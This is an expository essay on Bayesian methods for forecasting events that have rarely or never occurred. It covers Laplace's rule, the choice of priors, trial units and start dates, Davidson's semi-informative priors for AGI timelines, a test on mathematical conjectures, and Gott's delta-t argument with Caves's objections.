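Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend an informative prior, one that draws on what the analyst knows. The analyst still has to judge the prior's spread as well as its average, because two informative priors with the same average can give different estimates. For the contrast agent, a prior with the same average as theirs, but equivalent to having seen one whole reaction in 667 patients, would have given an estimate of 0.12% after the trial instead of 0.022%.

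### Choosing a prior, and what the first occurrence does to it

Laplace's rule suits an event that is certainly possible and for which the record is nearly all the evidence. If other evidence suggests the event is rare, the result is better read as a high estimate. The result also depends on what counts as one trial, so the rule should not be applied to an arbitrary unit of time.

Jeffreys's prior suits an event that is known to be possible, when processes of its kind tend to work either nearly always or hardly ever. Reporting its result alongside Laplace's shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of prior. Haldane's prior should not be used when the event has never occurred. The estimate should include some probability that the event is impossible when that is plausible, as it is for a suspected side effect with no known mechanism. Because the estimate is so sensitive to that probability,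 the analyst should state it and try several values.

One way to check a prior is to calculate how likely the observed record was under it. Before the first operation, the uniform prior gave only a 3.2% chance of 30 operations without a death, and Jeffreys's prior gave 10%. Neither prior matches the beliefs of a surgeon who expected a clean record all along, so that surgeon should look for a prior based on similar operations.

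Another check is to imagine the first occurrence. Suppose the surgeon's 31st patient dies.

| Prior | Estimate after 30 operations without a death | Estimate after a death at the 31st | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 3.1% | 6.1% | 1.9 times |
| Jeffreys | 1.6% | 4.7% | 2.9 times |
| Half on impossibility, half uniform | 0.1% | 6.1% | 62 times |
| Haldane, 1/(p(1 − p)) | 0 | 3.2% | from zero |

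A single death rules out a probability of zero, so the third prior now gives the same results as the first. Haldane's prior now has a proper posterior and gives the observed frequency, 1 in 31. The estimates ran from zero to 3.1% before the death but now differ by less than a factor of two. The choice of prior matters even less after further events. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) found similar results with the uniform and Jeffreys priors in safety data that contained adverse events.

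For any beta prior with *a* imagined occurrences, the first real occurrence multiplies the estimate by roughly (*a* + 1)/*a* when the record is long. An analyst can therefore work out *a* from how much a first occurrence would raise their estimate: doubling it implies an *a* close to 1, and tripling it implies an *a* close to 1/2. The prior that Winkler and colleagues chose for the contrast agent has *a* = 0.042, so a serious reaction in the 168th patient would have raised their estimate about 25-fold, from 0.022% to 0.53%.

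## Choosing the unit of exposure and the start date

Laplace's rule needs a number of trials. An operation is a natural trial, but an earthquake can happen at any moment, so the analyst has to decide how to divide up time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region where seismologists have kept watch for ten years without recording an earthquake. The local architects want to know the chance of another quiet decade. If a trial is a decade, there has been one trial, and the rule gives 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. If a trial is a year, there have been ten, and the chance of ten more quiet years is

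11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, or 52%.

The evidence is the same in both calculations, but the priors differ. A uniform prior gives the event a 50% chance on the first trial, however long the trial is. With decades as trials, the prior chance of a quiet first decade was therefore 1/2. With years as trials, it was 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, or 1/11, and with months it would have been 1/121. An analyst who picks a shorter trial is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that earthquakes are more frequent. After ten quiet years, the decade and year calculations differ by a factor of 1.3 on the chance of a quiet second decade, down from 5.5 for the first.

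### The time-invariant rule

One way out is to keep shortening the trial and see where the answer settles. Divide the quiet period T into N equal trials. The next period, t, then contains Nt/T trials of the same length, and Laplace's rule gives the chance that all of them are quiet as

(N + 1)/(N + Nt/T + 1).

As N grows, this approaches 1/(1 + t/T), which is T/(T + t). The chance that the event occurs within the next t is therefore

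t/(T + t).

This is the time-invariant rule, which gives a probability of 50% for the earthquake. Monthly trials are enough to get within a quarter of a percentage point of that. Gott's rule has the same form, but it starts from a thing's age rather than from a prior on rates.

The limit corresponds to a flat prior on the hazard rate r. In a very short trial of length d, the chance of the event is rd, so a uniform prior on that chance from 0 to 1 is a uniform prior on r from 0 to 1/d. As d shrinks, 1/d grows without limit. After a quiet period T, the posterior density of r is T exp(−rT), which has a mean of 1/T. The chance of a further quiet period t is exp(−rt), and averaging this over the posterior gives T/(T + t) again. The posterior also puts a 95% probability on rates below 3/T, the same figure as the rule of three.

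A flat prior over all positive rates puts almost all its weight on very high rates, so the rule is useless early in a record. After one month without an earthquake, it gives a 99% chance of one within the next ten years. Sevilla and Erdil advise against using the rule when the observed period is much shorter than the forecast period.

### Why the rule needs an imagined occurrence

Sevilla and Erdil first tried a different prior. Someone who knows nothing about a rate, they reasoned, should hold the same prior whether they measure the rate per month or per year. Only a density proportional to 1/r, which is flat in the logarithm of the rate, has this property. If the event has occurred S times in a period T, this prior gives the chance of no occurrence in the next t as

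(1 + t/T)^(−S).

With S = 0 the answer is 1, which would mean that an event that has never occurred never will. Like Haldane's prior, this prior fails when no events have been observed because it puts infinite weight on rates close to zero, which a period without events can't rule out.

Adding one imagined occurrence makes the total weight finite. It multiplies the density by r, because the chance of an occurrence is proportional to r, and this turns the 1/r density into a flat one. Each tenfold range of rates below 1/T then has about a tenth of the weight of the range above it. Setting S to 1 in the formula gives T/(T + t), the time-invariant rule.

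Adding the imagined occurrence therefore amounts to assuming that very low rates are improbable, which a record with no occurrences could not establish. Sevilla and Erdil accept that this makes the rule a poor guide where there is good reason to expect a long wait. They also derive the rule from a prior in which the probability that the event first occurs at step k is proportional to 1/k², but that prior also assumes that the event will eventually happen.

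When the event does occur, the imagined occurrence should stay in the calculation. Otherwise a record with one occurrence would give the same forecast as a record with none.

### How much the start date matters

Under the time-invariant rule, the forecaster doesn't need to choose a trial length but still has to choose a start date. The table gives the chance of the event within the next ten years.

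| Quiet years since the start date | Laplace's rule, yearly trials | Laplace's rule, monthly trials | Time-invariant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 66% | 67% |
| 20 | 32% | 33% | 33% |
| 80 | 11% | 11% | 11% |

Changing the trial length moves the answer by at most four percentage points. Changing the start date moves it by a factor of six.

Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* estimates how likely it was, as of 2020, that researchers would build artificial general intelligence by 2036. Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 20% if the count starts in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field. It gives 43% from 2000, about when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, and 7% from 1800. It gives about 0.2% from 5000 BC, a start date someone could argue for because people have always tried to automate their work.

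The effect of choosing one start date over another depends on the ratio between the two exposures, not the number of years between them. A nuclear war between two armed states became possible in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. In 2026, that start date gives an 11.5% chance of such a war within ten years. Moving the start date back to 1945 lengthens the exposure from 77 to 81 years and gives 11.0%, which is too small a difference to argue over.

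The start date also matters less when the prior already favors low rates. If the prior gives artificial general intelligence a 1-in-1,000 chance in the first year, Coefficient Giving's estimate is 1.5% with a start date of 2000 or 1956, and 1.2% with a start date of 1650.

### Tests for a start date

Coefficient Giving's criterion for the start date is that the event's absence before then should be very weak evidence about how likely it is afterwards. Three questions help to apply this criterion.

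1. When did the event become possible? Years in which it could not have happened are not evidence that it is rare. A bridge can't collapse before someone has built it.

2. When did someone first attempt it? This applies only to events that need deliberate effort, such as a discovery or an invention. It is the main argument for 1956 over 1800 in the case of artificial general intelligence.

3. When would people have noticed it? The ground under the seismologists' region could have moved at any time in the past million years, but a moderate earthquake before the first seismograph might have left no record. A devastating one would probably appear in the chronicles of nearby towns, so a forecaster who cares only about devastating earthquakes may be able to count several quiet centuries.

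The count should start at the latest of the dates that apply. Forecasters should choose this date before calculating, because seeing the result may tempt them to choose the date that gives the answer they expected. *Base rates and reference classes*, a lesson on forecasting, warns that too many arbitrary choices in defining a base rate let in the forecaster's biases.

Starting the count at a memorable event is tempting but can leave out relevant years. Suppose a country opened its first nuclear reactor in 1966 and has never had a meltdown. A forecaster in 2026 who counts from the Chernobyl accident of 1986 has 40 years without a meltdown and gets a 20% chance of one within ten years. Counting from the first reactor gives 14%. The later date leaves out 20 years in which a meltdown was possible and would have been noticed, only because an accident elsewhere drew attention to the risk. The later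 date would be defensible if the country had rebuilt its reactors after Chernobyl, so that the earlier years were weak evidence about the present ones.

A different error arises when the memorable event chosen to start the window is itself an occurrence of the kind being forecast. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of a Chilean earthquake of magnitude 8 or above within the next 7.5 years. They started their window with the latest such earthquake, which had struck in September 2015, about seven years before they wrote. Because they chose the window to start with that earthquake, its presence there is not evidence about the rate. Leaving it out gives 52%, while counting it as an ordinary occurrence would give 77%. Their calculation from a much longer record, with 14 such earthquakes since 1906, gives 56%, so in this case the corrected estimate from the short window was close to the long-run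 one.

If several start dates remain plausible, the forecaster can average their results. Equal weights on 5, 20 and 80 quiet years give a 37% chance of the event within ten years. Strictly, the weights should also reflect how probable the quiet spell was under each start date. Under Laplace's rule with short trials, a quiet spell is four times as probable if it is a quarter as long. That shifts the weights to 76%, 19% and 5%, and raises the average to 58%. But the shift depends on the flat prior's least believable assumption, that the event should have come almost at once. A forecaster who doubts that assumption should report the separate results instead of the 58% average.

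### Counting opportunities instead of years

Calendar time is a good measure of exposure only if each year brings about the same number of opportunities. If not, the same rule works with the opportunities themselves. With E units of exposure so far and e more expected in the period ahead, the chance of the event is

e/(E + e).

Suppose a new type of aircraft has made a million flights in ten years without a fatal crash and will make another 400,000 next year. Counting years gives a 9% chance of a fatal crash next year, and counting flights gives 29%. The 29% estimate is better if the risk per flight is roughly constant.

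Growth in exposure can make the start date almost irrelevant. Suppose exposure has doubled every year, with 1 unit in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. After n years the total is 2^n − 1, and the next year adds 2^n. The chance of the event next year is therefore

2^n/(2^n − 1 + 2^n),

which is 50.8% after 5 years and within a hundredth of a percentage point of 50% after 20. The next year will bring as much exposure as all of history so far, so it hardly matters when history began. In general, if exposure has long grown by a fraction g each year, the chance for the next year approaches g/(1 + g). The table gives that chance for several growth rates.

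| Yearly growth in exposure | Start date 5 years ago | 20 years ago | 80 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 20.9% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 29.1% | 23.2% | 23.1% |
| 100% | 50.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Similarly, according to a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, if the number of people interested in when advanced AI will arrive grows exponentially, the typical one lives only one doubling time before it arrives.

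The 50% estimate needs careful interpretation, because the rule would have given about the same figure in every earlier year. After the first year of a 20-year record in which exposure doubled every year, the rule would have put the chance of reaching the end without the event at about one in a million, compared with 1 in 20 if exposure had been constant. Twenty such years without the event are therefore strong grounds to doubt the flat prior. The rate per opportunity probably either started very low or fell as exposure grew.

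Measuring exposure in opportunities can also be the wrong choice. Flights carry similar risks throughout an aircraft's history, but a researcher-year isn't equally likely to produce a discovery at every stage of a field. Coefficient Giving prefers to treat each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial, because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort that artificial general intelligence will require. If total effort doubles every year, each year contains about 70 such trials. After 20 years of doubling, the chance of achieving it in the next year is 1 in 21, or 4.8%, the same as if we had counted calendar years, and the estimate again depends on the start date.

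The choice of unit can largely determine the estimate. Laplace's rule gives a 20% probability of artificial general intelligence by 2036 if each calendar year is a trial, and 71% if each researcher-year is. For accidents, I would count the opportunities for one to happen. Proportional increases in effort are usually easier to defend as the unit for discoveries.

Weighting the years can also make a very early start date usable. Coefficient Giving weighted each year since 5000 BC by world population, economic growth or technological progress, counting the average year since 1956 as one trial. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then amount to only 139 to 220 trials, and Laplace's rule gives a chance of 5% to 7% by 2036, instead of 0.2% with unweighted years.

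### A test on mathematical conjectures

Open mathematical conjectures can be used to test Laplace's rule because each has a rough start date and mathematicians notice when someone settles one. Sempere (2023), in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, took 206 conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems. He left out those without enough of an article to trace their dates and later progress easily. He estimated the year each conjecture first appeared and counted each calendar year since then as one trial. For example, a conjecture from 1970 had gone 52 years without a solution by 2022, so the rule gives it about a 5% chance of being solved within three years and 16% within ten.

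In November 2022, Sempere archived the dataset and the probabilities for 2027 and 2032 as *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival*. He ran 10,000 simulations to predict how many conjectures mathematicians would solve. The table gives the averages implied by his code and the 90% ranges he published. The last column gives a rival forecast based on *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, in which Bergal found that a constant rate with a half-life of 117 years closely fitted the survival of an older set of conjectures.

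| Years from November 2022 | Average under Laplace's rule | 90% range under Laplace's rule | Average at Bergal's constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.7 | 6 to 16 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 11 to 24 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 31.2 | 23 to 40 | 11.8 |

The two forecasts differ in how they treat a conjecture's age. Under Laplace's rule, a conjecture that has gone unsolved for a century is probably hard, so it is less likely to be solved next year than a newer one. At a constant rate, age makes no difference. A three-year count may not distinguish the forecasts, since the constant rate still has about a one-in-six chance of producing six or more solutions. A ten-year count would distinguish them better, since the constant rate has less than a 1% chance of producing 23 solutions in that time.

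Bergal's rate has problems too. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and difficulty may be part of what makes a conjecture famous. Sempere also found it odd that Bergal's data seemed to contain no conjecture proved between 2014 and 2020.

A commenter on Sempere's post objected that Laplace's rule has no units, so using months instead of years would make the predicted waiting times 12 times shorter. Sempere replied with the example of a 20-year-old conjecture, which has a 4.5% chance of being solved in the next year with yearly trials and 4.8% with monthly ones. The commenter, who had wrongly assumed that all the conjectures were new, withdrew the objection. It would be serious for new conjectures, since yearly trials give a 50% chance of a solution in the first year and monthly trials give 92%.

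Another reader doubted that the start dates measure effort, and asked whether mathematicians had tried to square the circle in every year from antiquity until 1882, when it was proved impossible. Growth in the number of mathematicians matters too. If the effort devoted to a conjecture had grown by 3% a year for a century, counting effort instead of years would raise the chance of a solution next year from 1% to 3%.

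Sempere's simulation treats the conjectures as independent, but a powerful new method or a change in the number of mathematicians could affect many of them at once. One reader therefore compared the whole experiment to a single draw from a distribution of yearly solving rates. Sempere agreed, though he still expected the experiment to be informative. Because the conjectures may not be independent, the true ranges should be wider than his, and a count just outside his ranges would be weaker evidence against the rule than it appears.

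The three-year check was due in November 2025, but Sempere's post still had no results in October 2026. He had said that a count outside his 99% range would make him more sceptical of applying the rule to arbitrary subjects. In that case, he would try the time-invariant version, or add imagined trials until the rule fitted the three-year count and then test that correction on later counts. The imagined trials are more promising, because the time-invariant version would hardly change the forecast for old conjectures.

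AI has since complicated the test. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that the best model settled 147 of 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, with computer-checkable formal proofs. Many of those conjectures have probably received less attention than the ones on Wikipedia's list, so the 30% success rate may not apply to that list. According to Scientific American, much of the AI help with another collection, the Erdős problems, has been searching the literature. If such a search shows that someone solved one of the 206 conjectures before November 2022, Sempere's rules exclude it from the dataset rather than count it as a success.

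The five-year count, due in November 2027, will therefore reflect both the progress mathematicians would have made without AI and any speedup from AI. Laplace's rule predicts about 17 solutions, assuming that each conjecture has a constant chance of being solved each year. If AI sharply raises that chance, the count could fall within the predicted range even if the rule overestimated how many conjectures mathematicians would have solved without AI.

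## Setting the prior from comparable ventures

Laplace's rule gives an event a 50% chance of happening on the first trial, which is absurdly high for most disasters or ambitious achievements that would be the first of their kind. If the founders of AI research had used the rule in 1956, they would have given artificial general intelligence a 91% chance of arriving within ten years.

A long record without the event shrinks this error but doesn't remove it. People had reasons to doubt that the event would happen soon even before the record began, since large research projects seldom succeed in their first year and most nuclear reactors never melt down. Laplace's rule leaves out these reasons and uses only the record.

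In 2021 Tom Davidson, of Coefficient Giving, published a way to put such knowledge into the prior. He used it to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His framework has four inputs: the start date, the definition of a trial, the probability f of success on the first trial, and the number of imagined successes, which controls how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate.

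### From the first-trial probability to a forecast

With one imagined success, b imagined failures and no real trials yet, the beta-prior formula a/(a + b + n) gives

f = 1/(1 + b).

It follows that 1 + b = 1/f, so after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(1/f + n).

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. With v imagined successes, the formula becomes 1/(1/f + n/v), which falls faster as n grows when v is small.

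For a forecast over the next m trials, we multiply their chances of failure. With one imagined success, most of the terms cancel, and the chance of at least one success is

m/(1/f + n + m − 1).

Davidson's simplest case counts calendar years from 1956 and sets f at 1/300. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, and 16 more years remained until the end of the forecast in 2036. The chance of AGI by then was

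16/(300 + 64 + 15) = 16/379 = 4.2%,

compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. Most of this reduction comes from the prior. An f of 1/300 already implied an 82% chance that the first 64 years would pass without AGI, so the record lowers the chance for the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364.

With one imagined success, the chance of success within the first 1/f − 1 trials is 50%. If f is 1/300, the median wait is therefore 299 years, and the chance of success in the first century is 25%. Most people will find these figures easier to judge than the chance of success in a single year.

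To choose the number of imagined successes, Davidson asked how much a run of failures should lower an initial estimate of 1/100. With a tenth of an imagined success, 50 failures lower it to 1/600, which he thought was far too much because 50 failures would be unsurprising. With ten imagined successes, even 100 failures lower it only to 1/110, which he thought was too little. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

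### Where 1 in 300 came from

Davidson drew on four classes of comparable cases.

| Comparison class | Assumption | Implied f |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that an established research field is trying to build | 25% chance of success within 100 years | 1/300 |
| Transformative technologies under development in 2020 | Ten under way, with fewer than 0.5 expected to succeed in a decade | Below 1/100 |
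| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two so far, with years weighted by technological progress | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Solved at the constant rate that Bergal found | About 1/170 |

He considered the first class the most informative. He listed 11 major advances, which took a median of 75 years to complete. That median alone implies an f of about 1/76, but the list contains only successes, so he chose a lower figure to allow for failed efforts. This class gave 1/50 on more optimistic assumptions, and the lowest value he thought it could support was 1/3,000.

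The second class helps set an upper limit on f, because too high a value, applied to every ambitious project, would predict more breakthroughs than anyone expects. A limit of 1/100 suits only projects that have already failed for about a century, since ten new projects with that f would produce an average of 0.9 successes in their first decade. For new projects, the limit should be about 1/190.

The third class has few members, and perhaps none with an impact as large as AGI's. The conjectures have the best data, but solving one is not much like building AGI. Davidson weighed the four classes informally and chose a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He called all the arguments fairly weak and said people could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

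Epoch AI's explainer wrongly gives his best guess for f as 4%, which is the resulting forecast. An f of 4% would have produced a forecast of 15%.

### How much each input matters

The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, with calendar years as trials. The first column of results uses a 1956 start date, one imagined success and no weight on impossibility. Each of the other columns changes one of these inputs.

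| First-trial probability | Base case | Start date of 2000 | Half an imagined success | 20% initial weight on AGI being impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 43% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.2% |

Varying f across Davidson's preferred range changes the forecast by a factor of six. When f is 1/300, none of the other changes moves the forecast by more than about one percentage point, because failures are weak evidence when success seemed unlikely from the start.

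Surprisingly, the most optimistic prior gives the lowest forecast in the last column. Laplace's rule gave only a 1.5% chance of 64 years without AGI. Someone who started with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible, and otherwise relied on Laplace's rule, should therefore have raised that probability to 94% by 2020. Davidson took such large shifts as a strong reason to keep f below 1/20.

### Counting research and computing power

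AI research has grown faster than research in general, and a count of calendar years ignores this. Davidson's second definition of a trial was a 1% increase in total researcher-years. He set f so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for US research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same forecast as before. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. At that rate, one year of AI research contains as many trials as 2.5 years in a typical field. That puts 159 typical years before 2020 and 40 between 2020 and 2036, so the forecast rises to

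40/(300 + 159 + 39) = 8%.

His third definition was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone had used to develop an AI system. To use this definition, he had to convert computation into an equivalent amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. The computation needed had halved about 5.5 times while total AI research roughly doubled, so Davidson treated five doublings of computation as equivalent to one doubling of research.

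He also expected the price of computation to fall 100-fold by 2036. With an f of 1/300 for calendar years, his forecast was 7% if the largest training run in 2036 cost $100 million and 13% if it cost $100 billion. He averaged these results with others based on estimates of the computation performed by a human brain and by evolution, and got 15%.

For his overall forecast, Davidson initially gave each of the three definitions a weight of 30% and gave 10% to AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights according to how probable each made the absence of AGI up to 2020, and arrived at an 8% probability of AGI by 2036. His low estimate of 1% used an f of 1/1,000, gave no weight to computation and put 20% on impossibility. His high estimate of 18% used an f of 1/100, faster growth in research and computing, and mostly late start dates. The range from 1% to 18% covers the inputs he found plausible,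 but he didn't state how likely it is to be right.

Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%. AGI did not arrive by then, but 4.6% would be a poor forecast today because Davidson designed the framework to exclude evidence about what AI systems can do. In 2021 he thought this evidence should lower the estimate for the next few years, since AI was still far from tasks such as scientific research. AI has since begun to settle open mathematical conjectures, and such evidence now supports a higher probability than the framework gives.

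### Objections to the framework

One commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong version of the same explainer, called the model useless. The commenter argued that there is no clear-cut first trial, and that even if there were, its probability would have no bearing on later trials.

The first point matters less than it seems, because f doesn't have to describe any particular year. A forecaster can start from a median wait of 299 years and calculate f from it. Using months instead of years makes f smaller, but the forecast for 2036 remains 4.2%. The exact start date also matters little. If AGI had no chance in the first ten years, so that the count began in 1966, the forecast would be 4.3%.

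The reader's more serious complaint was that progress is cumulative, so the earliest attempts at an invention have almost no chance, and success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. Another commenter replied that Edison found a filament for his light bulb by testing thousands of materials, each like a lottery ticket. The reader answered that Edison's tests came at the end of a much longer effort. Others had patented working bulbs about 40 years before Edison, and inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric bulb in hundreds of years of trying.

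The critic is right about the history, but a cumulative model needn't give a very different forecast. Suppose AGI requires two independent breakthroughs, each with an f of 1/100. The chance of achieving both within a century is 25%, the same as for a single venture with an f of 1/300. Early success is much less likely than for the single venture, because both breakthroughs have to happen. If we know only that at least one was still missing in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%, slightly above the single venture's 4.2%. Coefficient Giving's simulations with a longer sequence of steps came within a factor of two of the simple model after about 50 years.

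This defence holds only if the forecaster doesn't know how much of the work is done. The forecast would fall to 0.8% if both breakthroughs were still missing in 2020, and rise to 8.9% if one had already happened. A forecaster who can measure progress should use that measurement instead of treating the work as a series of identical trials.

A third objection, which is correct, is that choosing f requires the judgement that a rule such as Laplace's was meant to avoid. When f is 1/300 or below, that judgement largely determines the forecast. But Laplace's rule also includes a first-trial probability, set at 50% for every event, and stating f openly lets critics dispute the comparison cases behind it. Hindsight is harder to avoid. Anyone choosing f in 2021 knew that AGI had not arrived in 64 years, and if that knowledge led them to choose a lower f, they counted the same failures twice.

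### Setting f for another event

Data on comparable cases often come as the share s in which the event happened within k trials. With one imagined success, the matching first-trial probability is given by

1/f = 1 + k(1 − s)/s.

Suppose that 4 of 40 comparable chemical plants had a fatal explosion within 25 years of opening. Then s is 10%, k is 25 and f is 1/226. If a similar plant has run for 15 years without a fatal explosion, its chance of having one in the next 10 years is 10/(226 + 15 + 9), or 4%, compared with 38% under Laplace's rule.

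The procedure for other events is as follows.

1. Fix the start date and the trial first, because f has no meaning without them.

2. List several comparison classes, including the cases in which the event never happened. A list made up only of plants that exploded, or only of inventions that worked, will make f too high.

3. Convert each class into a value of f, or into an upper or lower limit if the data are thin.

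4. Weigh the classes by how closely they resemble the event. Keep a low and a high value as well as a central one.

5. Test the values by working out the chance they imply over the first 50 or 100 trials. Then apply them to similar ventures and see whether they predict far more firsts than anyone expects.

6. Use one imagined success unless there is a reason to change it. More are appropriate if the comparison cases all carry much the same risk, since a quiet record should then move the estimate less. If the event may be impossible, give that possibility its own weight.

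7. Update each value of f on the record, and report all the resulting forecasts along with the comparison cases behind them.

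## Forecasting from age alone with Gott's rule

Sometimes a forecaster has no comparable cases to build a prior from and knows only how long something has already lasted. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, proposed a way to forecast from that number alone. He had the idea in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall on a summer holiday. The Wall was eight years old, and Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he had no special knowledge of East-West relations.

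*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes Gott's account of his forecast. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its life. If he was at the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life was over, and the rest would last three times its present age, or 24 years. If he was at the end, the rest would last a third of its present age, or two years and eight months. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting for a further period between those two limits. It came down 20 years later.

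Gott published the argument in *Nature* in 1993 as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. The Copernican principle is the assumption that an observer's position is not special. Gott applies it to time and calls the result the delta-t argument. For something of age T and unknown total duration D, the argument is as follows.

1. If now is a random moment in the thing's life, the fraction of its life that has passed, T/D, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

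2. The thing will last at least a further Y times its age if D is at least (1 + Y)T. This is the same as saying that T/D is at most 1/(1 + Y).

3. A number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 has a probability of 1/(1 + Y) of being at most 1/(1 + Y). That is therefore the chance that the thing lasts at least a further YT.

Under Gott's rule, something has a 39/40 chance of lasting at least another 1/39 of its present age, and a 1/40 chance of lasting at least another 39 times its present age. The difference is 95%, so Gott's usual forecast is a 95% chance that the remaining life will be between 1/39 and 39 times the present age.

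| The Wall lasts at least another | Multiple of its age in 1969 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1/39 | 97.5% |
| 2 years 8 months | 1/3 | 75% |
| 8 years | 1 | 50% |
| 24 years | 3 | 25% |
| 312 years | 39 | 2.5% |

The median remaining life always equals the present age. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that the average is infinite because very long durations remain too probable.

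### A first event as the end of a quiet period

Under Gott's rule, the chance that something that has lasted for time T ends within the next t is t/(T + t), the same formula as the time-invariant rule. To forecast an event, Gott treats the period without it as the thing that will end. In October 1999, a reporter asked him when the Dow Jones share index would next have a record one-day fall. The record, 554 points, had stood for 723 days. He gave a 95% chance that, between 7 November 1999 and the end of 2076, the record would be broken or people would stop recording the index. The index broke the record on 14 April 2000, when it fell 617 points.

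His best-known forecast of this kind was about when the Chicago White Sox would next win the World Series, which they had last won in 1917. The journalist James Glanz asked him for it in 1996 and describes it in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (2000). Gott gave a 95% chance that the White Sox would not win in the next two years but would win before 5077, if the team still existed.

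The White Sox won the World Series in 2005. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) calculated the probability of a win by then, as of nine years earlier, when the team had gone 79 years without one. Gott's rule gives 9/88, or 10%. If each of the 30 major-league teams had an equal chance of winning each year, the probability would be 1 − (29/30)^9, or 26%.

One win isn't enough to show which figure was better. Giving every team an equal chance takes no account of the drought, and a team with a 1-in-30 chance each year would have only a 7% chance of going 79 years without a title. But about two teams in 30 would have a drought that long through luck alone, so it is weaker evidence of a bad team than the 7% suggests. Caves also considered the Chicago Cubs, who in 2008 had gone 99 years without a title. Gott's rule gave them a 50% chance of going another 99 years without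 one, compared with 3.5% if every team had an equal chance, and they won in 2016.

To apply Gott's rule to an event that has never occurred, the forecaster has to choose a period that the event would end and measure its age from its start date. Our species is 200,000 years old, so the rule gives it a 95% chance of lasting between another 5,100 and 7.8 million years, and a 1 in 2,001 chance of going extinct within a century. But humans have had nuclear weapons for only 81 years, and the rule gives a 55% chance that this period will end within a century. It could end through disarmament as well as extinction, so the 55% is not a probability of extinction.

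The argument also assumes that the quiet period will eventually end. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, objected that Gott had no right to assume this about the human race. Gott answered, using the musical *Cats* as an example, that if the show ran forever, nearly everyone who saw it would find it almost as old as the universe. A young show is therefore evidence against an endless run. This answer still depends on treating the observer as a random one from the show's entire run.

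### Why knowing the age changes the forecast

Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, accepts that the delta-t argument is correct for something whose age is unknown, but he objects to Gott's using it when the age is known. In one of Caves's examples, a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes. If the prisoner wakes at a random moment while it is ticking and can't see the dial, there is a 50% chance that at least half of the time remains. If the dial shows that 20 minutes have passed, the prisoner has exactly ten minutes left, but Gott's rule gives a two-thirds chance of at least ten more minutes and a 50% chance of at least 20 more.

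The same thing happens when durations vary. Caves also gives the example of an excited atom that decays at a constant rate, after 20 minutes on average. The table gives the chance that an atom that has been excited for a given time will stay excited for at least that long again.

| Time since excitation | True chance of lasting as long again | Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 90% | 50% |
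| 10 minutes | 61% | 50% |
| 20 minutes | 37% | 50% |
| 40 minutes | 14% | 50% |
| Unknown | 50% | 50% |

The 50% is correct on average over all the excited atoms an observer might come across at a random moment. It is too low for young atoms and too high for old ones, so the average is not useful to an observer who knows an atom's age.

Caves puts this in general terms. Let S(t) be the chance, judged before learning the thing's age, that it lasts longer than t in total. Learning that it has reached age T rules out every shorter duration and leaves the relative probabilities of the longer ones unchanged. The chance that it lasts at least a further YT is therefore

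S((1 + Y)T)/S(T).

Everything in this formula comes from the prior over durations. The assumption that the observer arrived at a random moment no longer appears in it, and is compatible with any prior. Caves concludes that the Copernican principle has no bearing on how long something of known age will last.

To test whether Gott believed his forecasts, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department in December 1999. Six were over ten years old. Under Gott's rule, each of them had a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it would not live that long, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By Gott's own rule, he would gain $3,000 on average from the six bets, with only an 11% chance of an overall loss. Gott declined, saying that he doesn't do bets. By mid-2008 all six dogs had died without reaching twice their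 1999 age. Under Gott's rule, the probability of that outcome was 1 in 64.

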